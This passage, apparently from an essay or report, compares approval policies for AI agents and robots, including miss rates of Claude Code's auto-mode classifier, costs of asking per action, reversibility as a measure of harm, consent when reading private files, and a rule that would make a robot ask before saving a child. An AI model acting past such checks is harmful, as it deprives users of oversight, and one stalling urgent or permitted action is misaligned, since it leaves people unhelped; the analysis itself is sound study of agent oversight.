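| Claude Code's auto mode | Falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session | Missed 11% of dangerous commands in the experiment and 17% of the 52 real cases | Targets irreversible and destructive actions |
| Haklidir's risk score for robots | Depends on the score | Untested | Always asks before an irreversible action |
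| Owner check in the 2025 model | One request for each action without an authorisation | Untested | None |

Asking about every action took roughly eight seconds per action. The standing rules saved thirteen seconds over the day, which could easily be due to chance. The saving might grow over a longer period because people write the rules only once. ConLeash, the interface from *Options, Not Clicks*, is a compromise that reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its inputs.

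The error rates don't reflect how much each error matters. An unwanted insurance policy counts the same as a permanently deleted file. Judging actions by whether they can be reversed is an attempt to correct for this, and it works well for files. Claude Code can edit files inside a project without review because users can inspect the changes through version control.

It works less well for consent. Claude Code also reads files without review, because reading doesn't change anything. But if a file contains Ben's private messages, reading it without his consent wrongs him even though the file stays the same, and nobody can undo that.

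None of these policies accounts for the harm that waiting for an answer can cause. Haklidir classes physical contact with a vulnerable person as irreversible, so a robot that strictly followed his rule would have to ask before pushing a child out of the path of a car.
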